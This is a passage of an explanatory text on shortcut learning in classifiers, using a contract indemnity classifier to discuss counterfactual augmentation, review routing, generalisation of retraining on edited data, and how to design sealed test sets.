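Hiding too much of the training text harms the classifier. Kaushik and colleagues removed every passage that the workers had edited from their original training reviews, and with them most of the evidence for the verdict. BERT's accuracy on the original test reviews fell from 87.4% to 49.2%, about the level of guessing. Hiding one word removes far less text, but in a short indemnity the keyword and "hold harmless" may be most of the evidence.

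### Correcting the answer without retraining

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unchanged and edits the text it receives. Another language model writes versions of the text that differ only in the shortcut, and the method averages the original model's predictions across these versions.

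One of their tasks was to classify people as attorneys or paralegals from their biographies. They fine-tuned six open models on data in which gender nearly always predicted occupation, then reversed the association in the test data. They report AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A model that guesses would score 0.5.

| Task and shortcut | No correction | Averaged predictions | Training on balanced data |
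|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, from gender | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Correctness of a mathematical solution, from the user's stated opinion | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |

These results are for models trained to predict both the text and its label. Models trained to predict only the label did clearly better on the mathematical task with balanced data (0.791 against 0.676).

The method suits decoys whose trigger word an editor can simply delete, but it suits keyword-free indemnities less well. An editor can change a person's gender without changing their occupation, whereas adding "indemnify" to "will pay whatever Customer loses" requires first recognising that the clause is an indemnity. If a language model can recognise that, the firm might as well ask it for the clause's category.

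Another option is to send doubtful clauses for review. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* recommends that models abstain or ask the user when the context is insufficient. The classifier's confidence is a poor guide to which clauses are doubtful, since it can be high even when the answer is wrong. It is safer to send every clause without trigger words, but the invented corpus has 8,960 of them. A lawyer reading one a minute at $550 an hour would need about 149 hours and cost about $82,000. If a language model screened them first, found 46 of the 50 indemnities and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, the lawyer would have about 224 clauses to read, which would take less than four hours.

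### How the second test goes wrong

Retraining nearly always improves the score on clauses like those the developer added, but the classifier may improve little on other kinds. Joshi and He tested this by training RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 natural language inference examples, either ordinary ones or pairs with a single type of edit, and testing it on several types of edit.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on replaced phrases | Tested on negation |
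|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 69.3% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 66.0% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 55.0% |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 66.8% |

A developer who trained and tested on inserted words would report a gain of 4 points, even though the same model lost 7 points on replaced words and 14 on negation.

Writers' habits can also inflate the score. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This difference did not reveal whether a review was favourable, because half the reviews in each group were. But if one language model rewrites only indemnities for a clause classifier, the classifier can learn to identify indemnities by that model's style. The same writers should therefore reword clauses from other categories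 too.

A random split causes a further problem when it puts one version of an indemnity in the training data and another in the test. The classifier can then recognise the parties, the kind of loss or the rest of the sentence. These invented results show how much the choice of test clauses can matter:

| Test clauses | Flagged before retraining | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword-free versions of indemnities used in training | 56% | 93% |
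| Keyword-free, new contracts, same writers and replacement phrases | 56% | 84% |
| Keyword-free, new contracts, writers and replacement phrases | 55% | 66% |
| Control paraphrases of the indemnities in the row above | 92% | 92% |
| Decoys from new contracts and writers | 45% | 15% |
| Standard wording from new contracts | 95% | 94% |

The classifier improved by 11 points on unfamiliar paraphrases, not 37. It mostly learned the added phrases, though its better results on decoys are a real benefit.

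### Designing the second test

The developer should divide the material before anyone writes a training paraphrase:

- Keep all versions of a clause, its decoys and any near-copies on the same side of the split, along with everything else from the same contract or template.
- Reserve whole rewriting operations for the test, such as splitting sentences. Reserve some replacement phrases as well. If the training clauses use "pay whatever Customer loses", the test can use "make good" or "at Supplier's expense".
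- Reserve some writers, and treat each language model as a writer.
- Have lawyers write a sealed set of paraphrases, controls and decoys, and add real clauses with unusual drafting. Someone outside the development team should keep it.

The sealed set is for the final decision about whether to use the classifier. Once a developer has studied the classifier's errors on that set and retrained in response, the set has become development data, and the next version of the classifier needs a new sealed set.

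The old and new classifiers should be tested on the same clauses, including an ordinary random test set, to show whether retraining has lowered accuracy on ordinary clauses. Some of the improvement may come from having more data, so it also helps to train a third classifier with the same number of extra clauses in standard wording, as Kaushik and colleagues did with reviews. Each version should be trained several times. When Joshi and He trained on examples with inserted words and tested on examples with replaced words, accuracy over five runs had a standard deviation of 4 points, so a single run could easily hide or exaggerate a gain of that size.

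The developer should also recount the words in the enlarged training set before retraining, because the added clauses can create new trigger words. Joshi and He found that the edited inference data strengthened two known shortcuts, word overlap and negation, although the edits were meant to weaken such cues.
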